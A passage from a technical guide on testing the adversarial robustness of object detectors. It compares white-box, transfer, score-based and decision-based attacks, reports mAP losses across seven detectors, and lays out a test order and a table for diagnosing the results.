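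A white-box attacker can run any score-based attack, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best score-based one. If a score-based attack beats the white-box attack in a test, the white-box test was too weak, possibly because of gradient masking. This is how Square Attack exposed the randomized ImageNet defense mentioned earlier.

A comparison between black-box and white-box attacks is fair only if both use the same images, goal and perturbation budget. Under an L0 budget, a better result from the black-box attack may not be due to the defense, since the black-box attack Sparse-RS beat white-box attacks even on an undefended classifier.

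White-box attacks normally do more damage than black-box attacks. *FrameShield* (2025) tested a system that spots unusual events in video and found that two black-box attacks, NES and Bandits, reduced the system's performance less than a 1,000-step white-box PGD attack did. Testers should expect this order, but it doesn't prove that the white-box attack was the strongest possible.

A failed score-based attack proves much less than a successful one, because the search may have run out of queries, followed a poor objective or become stuck. For example, PRFA's direct attack on YOLOv3 missed stronger perturbations that PRFA found by attacking FCOS.

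### White-box and transfer results can disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to black-box attacks. They ran EBAD on 500 COCO images with an L∞ budget of 10/255, using seven detectors in turn as the surrogate and as the target. The attack is white-box when the two are the same. Each black-box result used only one surrogate, which leaves no mixture of surrogates for EBAD to adjust, so it mostly measures transfer. The table shows the percentage of mAP lost:

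| Target | White-box attack | Average over the six other surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone | 43.38 | 4.41 |
| RetinaNet | 27.40 | 11.10 |
| YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone | 22.83 | 5.10 |
| FCOS | 18.27 | 6.62 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44 | 9.96 |
| GLIP | 14.85 | 4.58 |
| DETR | 8.01 | 7.85 |

YOLOv3 with MobileNet was the weakest of the seven detectors under white-box attack but the strongest under transfer attack, so a tester who used only transfer attacks would have ranked it the most robust.

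The correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, but with only seven detectors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. The transfer column also depends on the choice of surrogates. Four of the seven detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, so each of those four had three related surrogates. For the MobileNet detector, the most similar surrogate was the other YOLOv3, which did the most damage of the six.

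The white-box column measures vulnerability to EBAD, which isn't an especially strong white-box attack. In another of their tests, with ten iterations on Faster R-CNN, EBAD with one surrogate cut mAP by 22%, while TOG cut it by 56%. EBAD also did slightly less damage with ten iterations than with one. More iterations should not make an attack weaker, so this is another sign that EBAD wasn't minimizing the quantity the test measured.

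DETR showed such signs, losing 8.81% of its mAP to images made on RetinaNet and 8.17% to images made on YOLOv3 with MobileNet, both slightly more than it lost to the white-box attack. On 500 images, differences this small could be chance. But in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, DETR lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD images made on other detectors. Its small white-box loss came from a weak attack and was little evidence of its robustness.

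### An order for the tests

Before starting, the tester should fix the images, the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget and the definition of success, and use them for every attack. The undefended detector should go through the same tests. The order below puts the cheap and informative tests first:

1. **Adaptive white-box attack.** Run PGD on the classification loss, the localization loss and both together, with at least 20 steps and several step sizes. Attack the complete defended system, and replace any part that blocks the gradient. If the defense is random, average the gradient over several runs. Make new images for every version of the detector and report the worst result.
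2. **Transfer attack.** Make images on the undefended version and on a detector with the same backbone, then send each image once. Add an ensemble of surrogates if the attacker could have one.
3. **Score-based attacks from two families.** Run a random search, such as Square Attack or PRFA, and a gradient estimator, such as NES or SignHunter. Use several seeds and some smaller perturbation budgets. Start some runs from the transferred images.
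4. **Decision-based attack.** Use one that needs only boxes and labels, such as the Evaporate Attack or the version of BlackCAtt that Navaratnarajah and colleagues designed for this case. It checks whether the scores have misled the attacks in the previous step.
5. **Larger budgets.** Increase the queries and the perturbation until each attack breaks the undefended detector, then use the same settings on the defended one. An attack that can't break the undefended detector provides no evidence for the defense.

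In Zhang and Wang's tests, a white-box attack with a perturbation budget of only 2/255 cut the undefended SSD from about 72% mAP to about 4%. A score-based attack may need a larger perturbation to do the same.

The defended detector should also fail once the perturbation budget is large enough. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel the same shade of gray, and no detector can find a pedestrian in a blank image. If the attack still fails at that budget, the problem is in the attack or the test code.

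| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The white-box attack does the most damage, and damage grows steadily with the budget | The test is probably working | Report the white-box result as the current limit on robustness |
| A score-based or transfer attack beats the white-box attack by more than chance | Gradient masking, or a weak white-box attack | Repair the gradient, change the loss and step size, and repeat step 1 |
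| The white-box attack succeeds but the score-based attacks fail | The detector is vulnerable, and the searches didn't find the perturbation | Raise the query budget, change the objective or start from transferred images |
| The decision-based attack beats the score-based ones | Misleading scores or a poor objective | Compare the loss with actual success, and check whether the defense alters scores |
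| Only transfer attacks fail | The surrogates are too different from the target | Use surrogates with the same backbone |
| A smaller perturbation budget or fewer steps does more damage | The attack is stuck, or the defense recognizes only strong perturbations | Try smaller steps and keep the best image from every run |
| Every attack fails on both the defended and the undefended detector | The attacks are too weak or contain an error | Fix them before drawing any conclusion about the defense |
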